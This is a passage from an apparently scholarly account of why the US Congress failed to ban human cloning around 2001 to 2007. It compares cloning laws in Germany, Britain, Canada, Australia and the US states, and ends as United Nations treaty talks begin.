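After Advanced Cell Technology announced its cloned embryos in November 2001, Brownback and other Senate Republicans attached a six-month moratorium on all cloning to a railway workers' pension bill, along with a proposal to drill for oil in Alaska's Arctic wildlife refuge. Senator Rick Santorum said the combination was meant to attract more supporters. The Senate voted 94 to 1 against forcing a vote on the package, according to California Healthline's *Senate Votes To Delay Human Cloning Debate Until January*. To keep cloning out of the pension debate, Tom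 Daschle, the Democratic majority leader, promised that the Senate would consider a separate cloning bill in the spring.

In January 2002 Brownback introduced a Senate version of Weldon's bill. His chief Democratic partner was Mary Landrieu of Louisiana, who had voted against ending debate in 1998. On 1 May Arlen Specter, a Pennsylvania Republican, introduced the rival bill with Feinstein and others. It banned only the transfer of a cloned embryo to a womb, and it required laboratories doing research cloning to obtain informed consent and a review board's approval. These were two of twelve cloning bills in that Congress, according to the National Institutes of Health's *Legislative Updates*. Seven banned only reproductive cloning, and five banned both reproductive and research cloning.

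President Bush spoke at the White House in support of Brownback's bill on 10 April. The same day, 40 Nobel laureates announced their opposition to it (Congressional Research Service, 2002). In May, Tommy Thompson, the health secretary, wrote that he would recommend a veto of any bill that authorised research cloning. The Justice Department told a House subcommittee that police could not detect violations of Specter's bill, and raised the possibility that a cloned fetus might be subject to forfeiture to the government. When reporters asked Specter about enforcement, he said that law enforcement could handle it.

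By June an anti-cloning activist counted 42 senators for Brownback's bill, and Daschle said that nearly 60 wanted to protect research cloning while banning reproductive cloning. Both figures come from partisans. California Healthline's *Proposed Cloning Bans 'Appear Dead' in Senate, Passage Not Likely Anytime Soon* reported that the New York Times had found the Senate about evenly divided, with around 12 members undecided. By that count each side had about 44 firm votes, and would have had about 56 if it won over every undecided senator. By the activist's count, at most 58 senators could have backed Specter's bill. So neither bill could reach 60 votes unless some of the other bill's supporters accepted it.

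The total ban had 42 votes in both 1998 and 2002, although it had gained progressive allies in between. Republicans had fallen from 55 Senate seats to 49 over the same period, and at least two of the 42 supporters in 2002 were Democrats. But those two, Landrieu and Ben Nelson of Nebraska, were from conservative states. The anti-abortion groups had stepped back so that progressives could approach liberal senators, but no liberal senator publicly joined Brownback.

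### The contest over words

The 2002 Senate campaign over cloning was mostly about what to call the procedure. The Coalition for the Advancement of Medical Research, which had grown out of the 2001 fight over stem cell funding, led the defence of research cloning. By April it had about 70 members, including patient groups, companies and universities, and many had a financial interest as well as a medical one. National Journal pointed out that the University of Wisconsin, which had a seat on the coalition's board, held a stem cell patent that would become more valuable if research cloning stayed legal.

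The coalition's organisers began meeting in January. Its president, Michael Manganiello, told the Los Angeles Times, in the article *Cloning Receives a Makeover*, that they were fighting decades of science fiction, and asked, "What do you call this so that it's not seen as science fiction?" To most people "cloning" meant copying a person, as in *The Boys from Brazil*, a 1978 film about an attempt to clone Hitler. "Embryo" was also a problem, because senators who opposed abortion could not easily defend destroying one. The campaigners therefore adopted scientists' terms such as "nuclear transplantation" and "somatic cell nuclear transfer", and also spoke of "regenerative medicine".

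In February, Feinstein told a Senate Judiciary Committee hearing that there was "bad cloning and good cloning", and that nuclear transplantation to produce stem cells was the good kind. By June she was telling reporters that she said "stem cell research" or "nuclear transplantation" instead of "cloning". Specter went further and said of the research, "It isn't cloning at all." Mack, a former senator who now lobbied for the research, argued that the procedure did not create an embryo, because no sperm had fertilised the egg and nobody would place it in a womb.

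"Nuclear transplantation" accurately describes the laboratory procedure, but Specter's claim was wrong because the same procedure produced Dolly and creates an embryo with the donor's nuclear genes. Mack's argument has a similar problem, because Dolly developed from an embryo even though no sperm had fertilised the egg. Douglas Johnson, legislative director of the National Right to Life Committee, called the new terms "linguistic cloaking devices".

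Supporters of the ban warned of "human embryo farms". Bush used the phrase in his April speech, and the committee then ran radio advertisements in eight states in which a woman objects to people making human embryos and harvesting them "like crops". The phrase suggested something much larger and more developed than a five-day-old ball of cells, but the fear had some basis. A bill from Byron Dorgan, a North Dakota Democrat, would have let researchers implant a cloned embryo in a womb as long as they did not intend to create a cloned human being. National Right to Life warned that scientists could use this to grow fetuses for their organs. Mark Dayton of Minnesota withdrew his support for the bill when he learned that it could be read this way.

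Patients were the research coalition's best advocates. Muhammad Ali, Michael J. Fox and Christopher Reeve testified against a total ban, and the campaigners placed more than 30 opinion articles in newspapers. The campaigners promised more than the science supported. The Parkinson's Action Network's website suggested that, with enough money, a cure might be five years away. Weldon, who still treated patients once a month and whose father had diabetes, told the Senate hearing that nobody had yet cured even a mouse with stem cells from a cloned embryo. But a senator who met a paralysed constituent had to explain a vote against the research in person, and embryos had no relatives to lobby for them.

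In April a Hollywood group called CuresNow began airing a television advertisement with a married couple, Harry and Louise. Louise tells Harry that Congress may jail scientists for trying to cure their niece's diabetes. He asks whether the research is cloning, and she replies, "No. Uses an unfertilized egg and a skin cell." William Kristol's group, Stop Human Cloning, answered with a radio parody in which a couple called Harriet and Louis point out that this is how you make a clone. The health insurers who had created Harry and Louise in 1993 to attack Clinton's health plan sued over the use of the characters.

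#### What the polls measured

Poll results depended just as much on wording. Gallup found in May 2002 that Americans opposed cloning designed to produce a birth by 90 per cent to 8, and disapproved of cloning human embryos for medical research by 61 to 34, according to NRL News' *U.S. Senate Braces for Historic Votes on Human Cloning* (2002). The Pew Research Center asked about scientific experimentation on "the cloning of human beings" and found 77 per cent opposed and 17 per cent in favour. Washington Examiner's *The Politics of Cloning*, originally a Weekly Standard article in favour of the total ban, cited this result to argue against research cloning, although the question could easily have made people think of cloned babies.

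Polls commissioned by campaigners favoured their sponsors' positions. A survey for Stop Human Cloning summarised the arguments of both sides, and respondents agreed with the opponents of embryo cloning by 59 per cent to 26. Another question was whether they would vote for a candidate who supported "making legal" the cloning of embryos for experiments, which was misleading because no federal law prohibited it. Two days later, groups on the other side released a poll showing that two-thirds of the public supported cloning for research. National Right to Life complained that the pollster had never mentioned embryos. The surveys also differed in other ways, so they cannot show exactly how many people changed their answers because of the word "embryo". They suggest that many Americans had no settled view of research cloning, and a senator could find a poll to support either vote.

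#### How Hatch and Daschle came round

Orrin Hatch's support was the research coalition's most valuable gain, because he was a conservative with a long record of opposing abortion. The Los Angeles Times credits CuresNow with helping to persuade him. The group's founders, two film-industry couples who each had a child with diabetes, agreed to pay for advertisements in Utah, his home state. According to a Democratic aide, this assured Hatch that somebody would answer his anti-abortion constituents.

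But Hatch had doubts long before the advertisements. In 1998 he voted to end debate on the Republican bill, but he also wrote to Frist asking whether the single cell that nuclear transfer creates is an embryo. He was still undecided at the hearing in February 2002. There he called "therapeutic cloning" a "lousy name" and wondered whether scientists could use an egg that could not implant. He endorsed Specter's bill on 30 April. National Right to Life instead emphasised that biotechnology executives had named him their legislator of the year in 2000. The campaign probably made it safer for Hatch to act on an opinion he was already forming.

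Daschle, who controlled the Senate's calendar, changed his mind more openly. In 2001 he was "uncomfortable with even cloning for research purposes", but a year later he said he had not at first appreciated the scientific opportunities and wanted to spend more public money on the work.

### The negotiations of June 2002

Daschle offered Brownback a debate in which the Senate would vote on the total ban first and the reproductive-only ban second, with 60 votes needed and no amendments. Daschle wanted the final vote to be on the proposal he believed most senators supported. Brownback feared that once his bill had failed, some of its supporters would vote for Specter's so that they could say they had restricted cloning. He asked to be allowed to amend it, and Daschle refused. The talks collapsed on 12 June.

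Brownback had also told fellow Republicans that he might propose a compromise, a two-year moratorium on all cloning, because he did not have the votes for a permanent ban. UPI (2002) reported that the White House spokesman, Ari Fleischer, said on 12 June that Bush would not support the moratorium. Four weeks later a majority of Bush's Council on Bioethics proposed its four-year moratorium on research cloning.

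Specter's side was also looking for a compromise. BioWorld reported that Feinstein and her colleagues were considering tighter rules for researchers, and Specter suggested an independent panel to oversee the ethics of the work. These changes would have addressed some of the progressives' complaints about an unregulated industry, but they could not have satisfied National Right to Life, which objected that a proposed twelve-day limit on keeping cloned embryos would make it a crime not to kill them.

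Most of the organised progressive groups had wanted a moratorium from the start, and it was the one proposal that could, in principle, have united the alliance. Brownback had already tried for a six-month pause in late 2001, but he considered replacing the permanent ban with a moratorium only when he was losing. The compromise might well have failed anyway. Feinstein and Kennedy had already rejected a pause in research, and Brownback would have needed 18 more senators. Jeff Bingaman, a New Mexico Democrat who opposed the permanent ban, had hinted in a letter to a constituent that he might vote for a moratorium. There may have been others like him, but the White House rejected the idea, so nobody found out how many.

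On 13 June Brownback tried to prohibit patents on human organisms, including cloned embryos, and on the process of cloning them, by offering an amendment to a terrorism insurance bill. According to the Congressional Record (2002), he said that at least three such patent applications were pending, and that the Patent Office was rejecting them under the constitutional amendment that abolished slavery. He said his proposal was neither a ban nor a moratorium. Jeremy Rifkin's progressive signatories had protested against the same patents in January, so this was the closest any Senate proposal came to the left's case against cloning. On 18 June the Senate voted 65 to 31 to end debate on the insurance bill. After cloture, senators may offer only amendments that are relevant to the bill. Brownback's was not, so the cloture rule, which had protected research from a ban by requiring 60 votes, also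 kept his amendment from a vote.

| Date | Chamber | What members voted on | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 February 1998 | Senate | Ending debate on whether to take up the Bond–Frist–Lott total ban | 42 | 54 |
| 31 July 2001 | House | Greenwood's reproductive-only substitute | 178 | 249 |
| 31 July 2001 | House | Weldon's total ban | 265 | 162 |
| 3 December 2001 | Senate | Forcing a vote on a six-month moratorium tied to Arctic drilling | 1 | 94 |
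| 18 June 2002 | Senate | Ending debate on terrorism insurance, which excluded the patent amendment | 65 | 31 |
| 27 February 2003 | House | The Greenwood–Deutsch reproductive-only ban | 174 | 231 |
| 27 February 2003 | House | Weldon's total ban | 241 | 155 |
| 2007 | House | DeGette's reproductive-only ban | 204 | 213 |

### What stopped the bills

Abortion politics explains much of the voting. According to the Center for Genetics and Society, all 42 senators who voted to end debate in 1998 opposed abortion, and the House divided along nearly the same line in 2001, apart from a few liberal Democrats. But some opponents of abortion, such as Mack, Thurmond and Hatch, supported research cloning, particularly those who had illness in the family or had come to doubt that a cloned embryo was a human life. The abortion dispute also does not explain why members who all opposed cloning babies could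 not pass a law against it.

Critics said the biotechnology industry supported the narrow ban only to defeat the total one, and then let the narrow one die. Two of them, Richard Doerflinger of the Catholic bishops' conference and a former aide to Bond, made this charge in *Lobbying, old-time politics block legislation on human cloning* (2001), an investigation by the Center for Public Integrity, a non-profit newsroom. The aide said the industry had repeatedly declined to suggest better wording. Both men had worked to pass the Republican bill. Feinstein's spokesman said she had the votes to pass her bill and blamed the committee's leaders for never bringing it up.

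The industry's own words support the charge for 1998. *Senate Votes Down Effort to Expedite Ban on Human Cloning* (1998), a statement by the Biotechnology Industry Organization (BIO), says that BIO "does not believe it is necessary for Congress to enact a law". BIO preferred to rely on the Food and Drug Administration, which claimed authority over attempts to clone a child and said it would not permit one until the safety questions were resolved. The agency's position also made delay easier for senators, who could tell voters that nobody could legally clone a baby in the meantime.

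The industry had money and good connections, but its opponents also spent heavily on lobbying. BIO, whose president had once been Specter's chief of staff, spent more than $1.6 million on lobbying for all its issues between July 1997 and December 1998, or about $530,000 every six months. The National Right to Life Committee spent $418,000 in the first half of 2001, according to National Journal, not counting its grassroots campaigns. Donations are also a poor guide to votes. Frist sponsored the total ban although he received more than $1.3 million from health professionals, hospitals and drug companies over five years.

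After 2001 it mattered less whether the industry sincerely supported a ban on reproductive cloning alone. In a December 2002 press release, the Coalition for the Advancement of Medical Research (2002) called on Congress to pass such a ban quickly. A press release is weak evidence of hard lobbying, but even hard lobbying would probably not have been enough. The House had rejected that approach by 71 votes, and Bush's health secretary had promised to recommend a veto, which Congress could override only with a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

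The Senate's rules explain why neither bill got a vote in 2002, but they explain less about why no ban became law. In 1998 the total ban lacked a simple majority. In late March 2002, by the Center's estimate, both bills were still a few votes short of a majority. If 51 votes had been enough, Specter's bill might have passed the Senate that summer, but the House had already rejected it. The House and the president favored Brownback's bill, so the 60-vote requirement mattered most to him, but he never showed that he had 51 votes.

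The best explanation is that each side preferred no law to the other side's law. National Right to Life called a reproductive-only ban "far worse than no legislation at all" and warned senators that it would count even a vote to end debate on Specter's bill as a vote for "clone and kill". Research advocates found Weldon's bill unacceptable, as it would have sent researchers to prison. They could accept having no federal ban, since laboratories were free to work and the Food and Drug Administration was an obstacle to anyone trying to produce a cloned child. No law was the second choice of both sides, so Congress passed no ban, even though nearly every member said that reproductive cloning should be illegal.

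Weldon and Brownback reintroduced the total ban in 2005 and 2007 but made less progress than before. In 2007, with Democrats in control of the House, Diana DeGette of Colorado brought a permanent ban on reproductive cloning alone to the floor. It lost by 204 votes to 213, according to *Cloning Policy in the United States*, from The New Atlantis, whose editors favoured a total ban. This was the closest the House had come to passing such a ban.

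## National and state laws that did pass

Germany banned human cloning more than six years before the first cloning bill reached the US Congress. Britain, Canada and Australia passed bans between 2001 and 2004, while the US Senate was deadlocked, and by 2015 seventeen American states had bans. Religious conservatives and progressive critics of biotechnology often both wanted bans in these places too, but they seldom campaigned together, and in Germany they voted on opposite sides.

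### Germany's Embryo Protection Act of 1990

After West Germany's first birth by in vitro fertilisation (IVF, in which eggs are fertilised in a laboratory) in 1982, the government asked a working group under Ernst Benda, a former head of the Constitutional Court, to propose rules. In 1985 the group recommended criminal penalties for creating embryos for research, but it would have allowed some experiments on embryos left over from fertility treatment. The political parties decided to forbid those too. Banchoff (2008), in *Stem Cell Politics in Germany and the United States*, attributes their broad agreement to the constitution and the memory of Nazi eugenics. The constitution begins by declaring human dignity inviolable, partly in response to Nazi crimes, and the memory of eugenics gave Christian Democrats, Social Democrats and Greens a common reason to distrust research on embryos. Only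 the Free Democrats, a small liberal party, favoured some of it. The Catholic bishops and the main Protestant church issued their first joint policy declaration, which opposed using human life merely as a means, however great the research goals.

Germany's *Embryo Protection Act* (1990) makes it a crime to create an embryo with the same genetic information as another embryo, fetus or person, living or dead, or to transfer such an embryo to a woman. Both offences carry up to five years in prison or a fine, and attempts are crimes too. The act also outlaws fertilising an egg for any purpose except pregnancy, and using an embryo for any purpose except its own preservation. Germany therefore banned all human cloning as part of a wider ban on research that destroys embryos.

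According to the record of the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, Germany's Embryo Protection Act passed on 24 October 1990 with the votes of the governing coalition of Christian Democrats and Free Democrats alone. Banchoff is wrong to write that majorities of Christian Democrats, Social Democrats and Greens supported it. All the parties did want cloning banned. Heinrich Seesing, a Christian Democrat, told the house that it was united on that point, and Herta Däubler-Gmelin, speaking for the Social Democrats, called the ban self-evident. She voted against the Act because she thought it too weak. It let clinics freeze embryos and use donated sperm, and it let doctors select sperm by sex to spare a child a severe hereditary disease, which she called the first legal step towards positive eugenics. She also thought criminal law too crude a tool on its own, and wanted a full law on reproductive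 medicine that would draw on professional and civil rules as well.

The Greens went much further, demanding in their motion for a resolution, Schmidt's *Entschließungsantrag* (1990), that Germany stop IVF altogether, along with the collection of eggs from women. They argued, largely on feminist grounds, that IVF failed to produce a child more than nine times in ten, that it exposed women to dangerous hormone treatment, and that the government's bill treated the woman as a supplier of eggs while giving the embryo its own legal protection. Their position had hardened since 1988, when they published a draft law alongside the Justice Ministry's *Diskussionsentwurf eines Gesetzes zum Schutz von Embryonen* (1988). The Greens' 1988 draft would still have allowed couples to have IVF with their own eggs and sperm.

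The Nazi past united the parties on cloning, but it also gave the left reasons to vote against the Act. Schmidt told the Bundestag that the clause on sperm selection, which names one form of muscular dystrophy, was the first since 1945 to single out a disability as grounds for selection, as the Nazi sterilisation law of 1933 had done. The speakers agreed more than the vote suggests. Däubler-Gmelin and Friedrich-Adolf Jahn, the junior justice minister who defended the bill, both warned of the homunculus, the little man made in a flask in Goethe's *Faust*.

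Nobody had yet isolated human embryonic stem cells, so the bill's supporters faced no campaign by patients. Seesing said he had not heard of any important research aim that required human embryos. That was reasonable in 1990 and much harder to maintain after scientists isolated the cells in 1998, but the ban held. In January 2002 the Bundestag voted by 340 to 265 to let scientists import stem cells that laboratories abroad had derived before that year, while keeping the ban on destroying embryos in Germany. In April 2008 it moved the cut-off date to 1 May 2007, according to DRZE's *Legal regulation of stem cell research in Germany*, a guide from a German bioethics centre. In 2004 the country's National Ethics Council unanimously opposed reproductive cloning in *Klonen zu Fortpflanzungszwecken und Klonen zu biomedizinischen Forschungszwecken*. Its members disagreed about research cloning but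 agreed that Germany should not permit it for the time being.

Parliament last amended the Act in 2011, when it allowed genetic testing of IVF embryos in narrow circumstances. Biopolitical Times' *Germline Editing* (2024) reports with disapproval that scientists are now pressing for access to embryos. The Leopoldina, Germany's national academy of sciences, publishes experts' complaint that a purely penal law no longer fits medical practice. Däubler-Gmelin said something similar in 1990. The Greens had dismissed the Act as symbolic, but CBHD, an American Christian bioethics centre, presents it as a model for other countries in *The 35th Anniversary of Germany's Embryo Protection Act*.

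### Britain's Human Reproductive Cloning Act of 2001

British governments of both main parties had supported embryo research since the 1980s. Parliament legalised it in 1990 for embryos up to fourteen days old, under licences that the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority began issuing in 1991. In December 2000 the House of Commons voted 366 to 174 to widen the permitted purposes of research so that scientists could create cloned embryos for stem cells. Britain had no separate law against reproductive cloning, because ministers relied on the Authority to refuse to license it.

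The ProLife Alliance, an anti-abortion group, challenged this arrangement in court, arguing that the 1990 law's definition of an embryo covered only fertilised eggs. The High Court agreed on 15 November 2001. The UK government explained in its notes to the legislation that followed that the Authority could no longer prevent reproductive cloning by refusing a licence, because nobody needed one. Britain, like the United States, briefly had no national law against reproductive cloning.

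The UK Parliament filled the gap in nineteen days with the *Human Reproductive Cloning Act 2001*, which became law on 4 December. Its one offence is placing in a woman "a human embryo which has been created otherwise than by fertilisation". The maximum penalty is ten years in prison, an unlimited fine or both, and prosecutions in England and Wales need the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions. The Act does not cover research. The ProLife Alliance's successful court case had therefore led to the kind of law that American anti-abortion groups considered worse than none.

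It also lost the case when the Court of Appeal overturned the ruling in January 2002. In March 2003 the House of Lords, then the highest court, confirmed that the 1990 law did cover cloned embryos. Research cloning again required a licence, and in 2004 the Authority gave the first one to scientists in Newcastle. The UK Parliament repealed the 2001 Act from October 2009, but cloning a child remained illegal under a broader rule in a 2008 law. Clinics may now transfer only a "permitted embryo", which comes from an egg and a sperm and has no altered DNA or added cells. Ministers can make exceptions to prevent serious mitochondrial disease, which children inherit through the small amount of DNA outside the egg's nucleus, and Parliament approved such an exception in 2015.

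### The Council of Europe's protocol of 1998

Germany and Britain both stayed out of the one binding international ban on cloning, for opposite reasons. The Council of Europe, which has more than forty member states and is separate from the European Union, opened the ban for signature in Paris on 12 January 1998, less than a year after the Dolly announcement. The ban is a protocol to the Council's convention on human rights and biomedicine and came into force in March 2001. It prohibits any intervention that seeks to create a human being genetically identical to another, living or dead. It sets no prison term because the convention leaves suitable penalties to each state's own law.

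The drafters avoided the dispute over research by letting each country decide what counts as a "human being". When the Netherlands signed, it declared that the term meant only a person who had been born, which limited the ban there to reproductive cloning. A country that regarded the embryo as a human being could read the text as a ban on all human cloning. About two dozen states have ratified the protocol.

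Only states that have signed the main convention may join the protocol. Germany never signed, because critics there thought the convention protected people too little, especially patients unable to consent to research. Britain never signed either. Article 18 of the convention forbids creating embryos for research, which British law allowed. The protocol's ambiguity made it acceptable to other countries but could not bring in these two, because they objected to the convention rather than to the ban on cloning.

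### Canada's Assisted Human Reproduction Act of 2004

A decade before Dolly, Canadian feminists began the process that led to a ban on cloning. In 1987 a coalition co-founded by the sociologist Margrit Eichler started pressing for a public inquiry into reproductive technology, and in 1989 the federal government appointed a royal commission. The commission reported in 1993 and recommended criminal bans on cloning embryos, on commercial surrogacy and on the sale of eggs, sperm and embryos. Health Canada, the federal health department, dates the government's work on the subject from that report. In 1995 the government introduced a voluntary moratorium on nine practices, including embryo cloning. A bill followed in 1996 but died when Parliament dissolved for the 1997 election.

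The government introduced a new bill in May 2002. *The Proposed Act Respecting Assisted Human Reproduction* (2002) set out three aims: to help people have children safely, to prohibit unacceptable practices such as cloning, and to keep research within a regulated system. The bill also provided for a national agency to license and inspect clinics and laboratories. It lapsed twice when parliamentary sessions ended, but the government reintroduced it each time, and it became law on 29 March 2004.

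Canada's *Assisted Human Reproduction Act* (2004) bans creating a human clone by any technique, or transplanting one into a person, an animal or an artificial device. It also forbids making embryos in the laboratory except to produce a child or to improve or teach assisted reproduction. *Is research in Canada limited to "surplus" embryos?* points out that the two clauses together rule out creating embryos specifically for most research, including stem cell work. Scientists could still use embryos left over from fertility treatment. The maximum penalty is ten years in prison and a fine of 500,000 Canadian dollars.

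The Act contained much that Norsigian and her colleagues were seeking in Washington. Its opening principles acknowledge that reproductive technology affects women more than men, and it bans payment for eggs and commercial surrogacy. Religious conservatives got the total ban on cloning but not protection for every embryo. In *Bill C-13*, the Evangelical Fellowship of Canada called the prohibitions "long-awaited and important" and regretted that researchers could still destroy embryos. The bill covered so many subjects that feminists and evangelicals could each support much of it without cooperating. Its breadth also slowed it down, and the Act came more than ten years after the commission's report.

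The Act's breadth also made it vulnerable in court. Quebec argued that most of it regulated medicine, a provincial responsibility, but accepted the ban on cloning as a proper use of federal criminal law. In December 2010 a divided Supreme Court struck down most of the licensing system and left the prohibitions in place. Parliament rewrote the Act in 2012, and the government closed the national agency. The ban on cloning was still in the Act in May 2026. Canada kept the criminal prohibitions that conservatives and feminists wanted, but lost most of the federal regulation that feminists had also wanted.

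### Australia's ban of 2002 and its review

Australia's federal government introduced a single bill in 2002 that banned cloning and also set up a licensing system for research on surplus IVF embryos. The major parties gave their members a conscience vote, which let them vote as they wished. The House of Representatives then split the bill in two, the only time it had done so as of Sherd (2007), *The Research Involving Embryos and Prohibition of Human Cloning Bill 2002*. Members who opposed all embryo research could now vote for the cloning ban without endorsing the research. The US Congress had deadlocked because every cloning bill there also settled the question of research.

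Australia's *Prohibition of Human Cloning Act 2002* banned all human cloning and set a penalty of up to fifteen years in prison for creating a cloned embryo. It also outlawed commercial trade in eggs, sperm and embryos. Section 25 required an independent review to start soon after the Act's second anniversary and to report by the third.

John Lockhart, a retired judge, led the review. His committee reported on 19 December 2005, exactly three years after the Act became law, according to *Prohibition of Human Cloning for Reproduction and the Regulation of Human Embryo Research*, a speech to the House by the Labor MP Vamvakinou (2006). The committee recommended letting scientists clone embryos for research under licence and keeping the ban on reproductive cloning. Prime Minister John Howard's cabinet did not want to reopen the matter. The government commissioned its own study, which found no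 significant scientific change since 2002. According to BioEdge, a bioethics newsletter, a member of the Lockhart committee called this study "a fairly shallow analysis", and an IVF specialist replied that science had not advanced because the law forbade the work.

The New Atlantis describes how supporters of the research bypassed the cabinet. Earlier in 2006, members of parliament had used a conscience vote to take control of an abortion drug from the health minister, Tony Abbott, a Catholic opponent of abortion. Supporters of research cloning then demanded a conscience vote too, and Howard, unsure of his party's support, agreed. Kay Patterson, a former health minister in his government, introduced a private bill based on Lockhart's recommendations. A Senate committee backed it five to three, according to BioEdge's *Australian Report Splits on Cloning*. The bill passed the Senate by 34 votes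 to 32, after a late amendment that banned human–animal hybrid embryos except for testing sperm. They Vote For You, a website that tracks parliamentary votes, records that senators also voted narrowly to raise the penalties to fifteen years.

The House passed the bill by 82 to 62 on 6 December. According to Echo Education, Howard, his two deputies and the new Labor leader, Kevin Rudd, were among those who argued that the sanctity of human life came before possible cures. Bills rarely pass in Australia when both party leaders oppose them, and this one did only because members were free to vote against their leaders. Parliament renamed the original law the *Prohibition of Human Cloning for Reproduction Act 2002*. Making a cloned embryo now requires a licence, and placing one in a woman remains a crime. States have matching laws, including New South Wales's *Human Cloning for Reproduction and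 Other Prohibited Practices Act 2003*.

According to ACT Hansard (2008), a critic of the change told the Australian Capital Territory's legislature that Lockhart's committee had no religious minister or representative of the general community and was "blinkered" by scientific ambition. The committee's membership mattered because the review clause gave its findings an official standing that a lobby group's report would not have had. The clause did not end the ban by itself, so Australia's ban, unlike a moratorium, would have continued if the Senate had rejected Patterson's bill. Biopolitical Times' *Cellular reprogramming and bans on reproductive cloning* describes a similar proposal by the bioethicist Bernard Lo and his colleagues. They would keep a ban on reproductive cloning until there is persuasive evidence of safety and public agreement to lift it, and would never let it end because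 nobody renewed it.

### The American states

In 2015 The New Atlantis counted seven states that banned all human cloning: Arizona, Arkansas, Michigan, North Dakota, Oklahoma, South Dakota and Virginia. Ten banned only reproductive cloning: California, Connecticut, Illinois, Iowa, Maryland, Massachusetts, Missouri, Montana, New Jersey and Rhode Island. More than half the states had no cloning law, including Oregon, where Mitalipov's team made its stem cells from cloned embryos in 2013.

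State laws varied in scope, penalties and legal form. California imposed a five-year moratorium on reproductive cloning in 1997 and made the ban permanent in 2002, while allowing research. The penalties are fines, up to $1 million for a company. Michigan banned all human cloning in 1998, with penalties of ten years in prison and a $10 million fine. Missouri voters added a ban on reproductive cloning alone to the state constitution in 2006, by about 51 per cent to 49. The legislature has responded since 2007 by refusing state money for human cloning in each budget.

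Iowa banned all human cloning in 2002, then replaced that law in 2007 with a ban on reproductive cloning only. Australia also moved towards permitting cloning for research, and no one in either place seriously proposed permitting reproductive cloning at the same time.

Some of the states most supportive of research adopted rules that progressive critics had wanted. California, whose voters committed $3 billion to stem cell research in 2004, lets researchers reimburse women's expenses for providing eggs but not pay them a fee. Massachusetts also bans payment. Because Mitalipov's laboratory had paid women up to $5,000 for eggs, publicly funded laboratories in California could not use the cells it produced. Norsigian's worry about a market in eggs had more effect in states that allowed research cloning than in Congress. New York, however, let its publicly supported laboratories pay women for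 their eggs.

### Conditions that recur

Four countries are a small sample of those that have banned human cloning. The New Atlantis reports that more than thirty countries had banned all human cloning by 2005, and Biopolitical Times counts about five dozen with a ban on reproductive cloning. But the four differ enough from one another, and from the United States, to test the usual explanations of why a ban passes.

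| Country | National regulator before the ban | Who controlled the vote | Scope when passed | Research cloning now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | No | Governing coalition | Total | Illegal |
| Britain | Yes | Government | Reproductive only | Legal with a licence |
| Canada | No | Government, after long delays | Total | Illegal |
| Australia | No | Members, in a conscience vote | Total | Legal with a licence |
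| United States | No | Senate needed 60 votes to end debate | No federal ban | No federal ban |

An existing regulator made a narrow ban easier to pass. In Britain the Authority already inspected laboratories and enforced the fourteen-day limit, so a member of Parliament could vote to outlaw reproductive cloning without leaving private companies' research unsupervised. American progressives who distrusted the biotechnology industry could not count on similar oversight. A total ban did not require a regulator. Germany passed its ban without one, and Canada has kept its ban after closing the regulator it created.

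Abortion was a calmer subject in three of the countries. Canada had had no criminal abortion law since 1988, Britain had largely settled the question in 1967, and in Australia it was mainly a matter for the states. But in Germany in 1990, the parties were fighting over which abortion law the newly united country should have, and Jahn taunted the Greens in the cloning debate by inviting them to defend the unborn as consistently on abortion. Unlike in the United States, a German politician's view of abortion did not determine their view of embryo research. The Greens supported abortion rights and wanted tighter limits on research than the Christian Democrats did. Norsigian and Kimbrell held a similar combination of views in the United States, but they relied on open letters, while the Greens had seats in parliament.

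Control of the timetable helped most where the government was in a hurry, as in Britain. It did not guarantee speed in Canada, and in Australia the cabinet lost control altogether. A more consistent difference from Congress is that a simple majority was enough in all these countries, as it was in most American statehouses. Patterson's bill passed the Australian Senate with 34 votes, fewer than half of the chamber's 76 seats, and would have failed under the US Senate's rules. Where one side of the embryo dispute was strong enough, it could pass the version it preferred without the other's consent. Congress could have done the same only if the House, the Senate and the president had all preferred the same version.

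Only Britain began with a ban limited to reproductive cloning. Australia adopted one four years after passing a total ban, and Canada and Germany never did. Willingness to accept a narrower ban therefore only partly explains why these countries passed laws when Congress did not. The more common compromise concerned surplus embryos. Canada and Australia banned the creation of cloned embryos but let scientists use embryos that fertility clinics would otherwise discard, so neither side got everything it wanted. Some Australian scientists stood to gain from the 2002 compromise because Victoria had banned research that destroys embryos, and the federal law opened a legal route to it. Weldon's bill would have had much the same result in the United States, but it offered researchers nothing in return. Federal law already let American scientists use surplus embryos with private money, so Congress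 could not offer them that permission in exchange for a cloning ban.

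## The failed treaty at the United Nations, 2001–2005

On 7 August 2001, a week after the US House of Representatives passed its total ban on cloning, France and Germany asked the United Nations General Assembly to begin work on a convention against reproductive cloning. Some researchers had announced that they would soon try to clone people, and a national ban could not stop them from working in a country without one. France and Germany therefore wanted a treaty that every state would ratify. They left research cloning out of the proposal, although neither country allowed it at home.

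Christian Much, who led the German delegation, told the Assembly's legal committee in November that the sponsors had kept the subject narrow to "win a speedy consensus", according to the United Nations' *Summary record of the 27th meeting* (2001). Wurst's *Cloning* (2002), an article for the news service UN Wire, quoted him as saying that negotiators should not "hold one good idea hostage to a second good idea". He also assured C-Fam, a Catholic lobbying group that wanted a total ban, that research cloning worried him too, according to the group's *UN Begins Considering “Clone and Kill” Convention*. He planned to secure the part of the ban that everyone agreed on and leave the argument about research until later. In the meantime any country could go further in its own law, as both sponsors had.

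The proposal went to the Sixth Committee, which handles legal questions for the Assembly and includes every member state. A motion needs a majority of those voting, not counting abstentions, but the committee prefers to act by consensus. In December 2001 the Assembly set up an open-ended committee to agree on a mandate for the talks, according to the official chronology, the United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning* (2002). Drafting could not start without that mandate, so a group of states that disliked the treaty's scope could delay it by holding up agreement on the mandate.

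At first the proposal seemed to have almost no opponents. More than 40 states backed it, and the committee approved it without a vote. The main objection came from Archbishop Renato Martino of the Holy See, which can speak at the United Nations but cannot vote. He said that research cloning created human beings in order to destroy them, and was an even graver offence than cloning a child. *Negotiating the UN Declaration on Human Cloning* (Arsanjani, American Journal of International Law, 2006) lists ten states that sponsored the first resolution and later opposed its approach, including Italy, Spain, Nigeria and Uganda.

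### The demand for a total ban

Carolyn Willson set out the American case when the talks opened in New York in February 2002. According to a United Nations press release, she said that a ban on reproductive cloning alone would authorise the destruction of embryos and could not be enforced, which was the religious conservatives' argument in Washington. She also warned of a trade in women's eggs and of eugenics, as their progressive allies were doing there.

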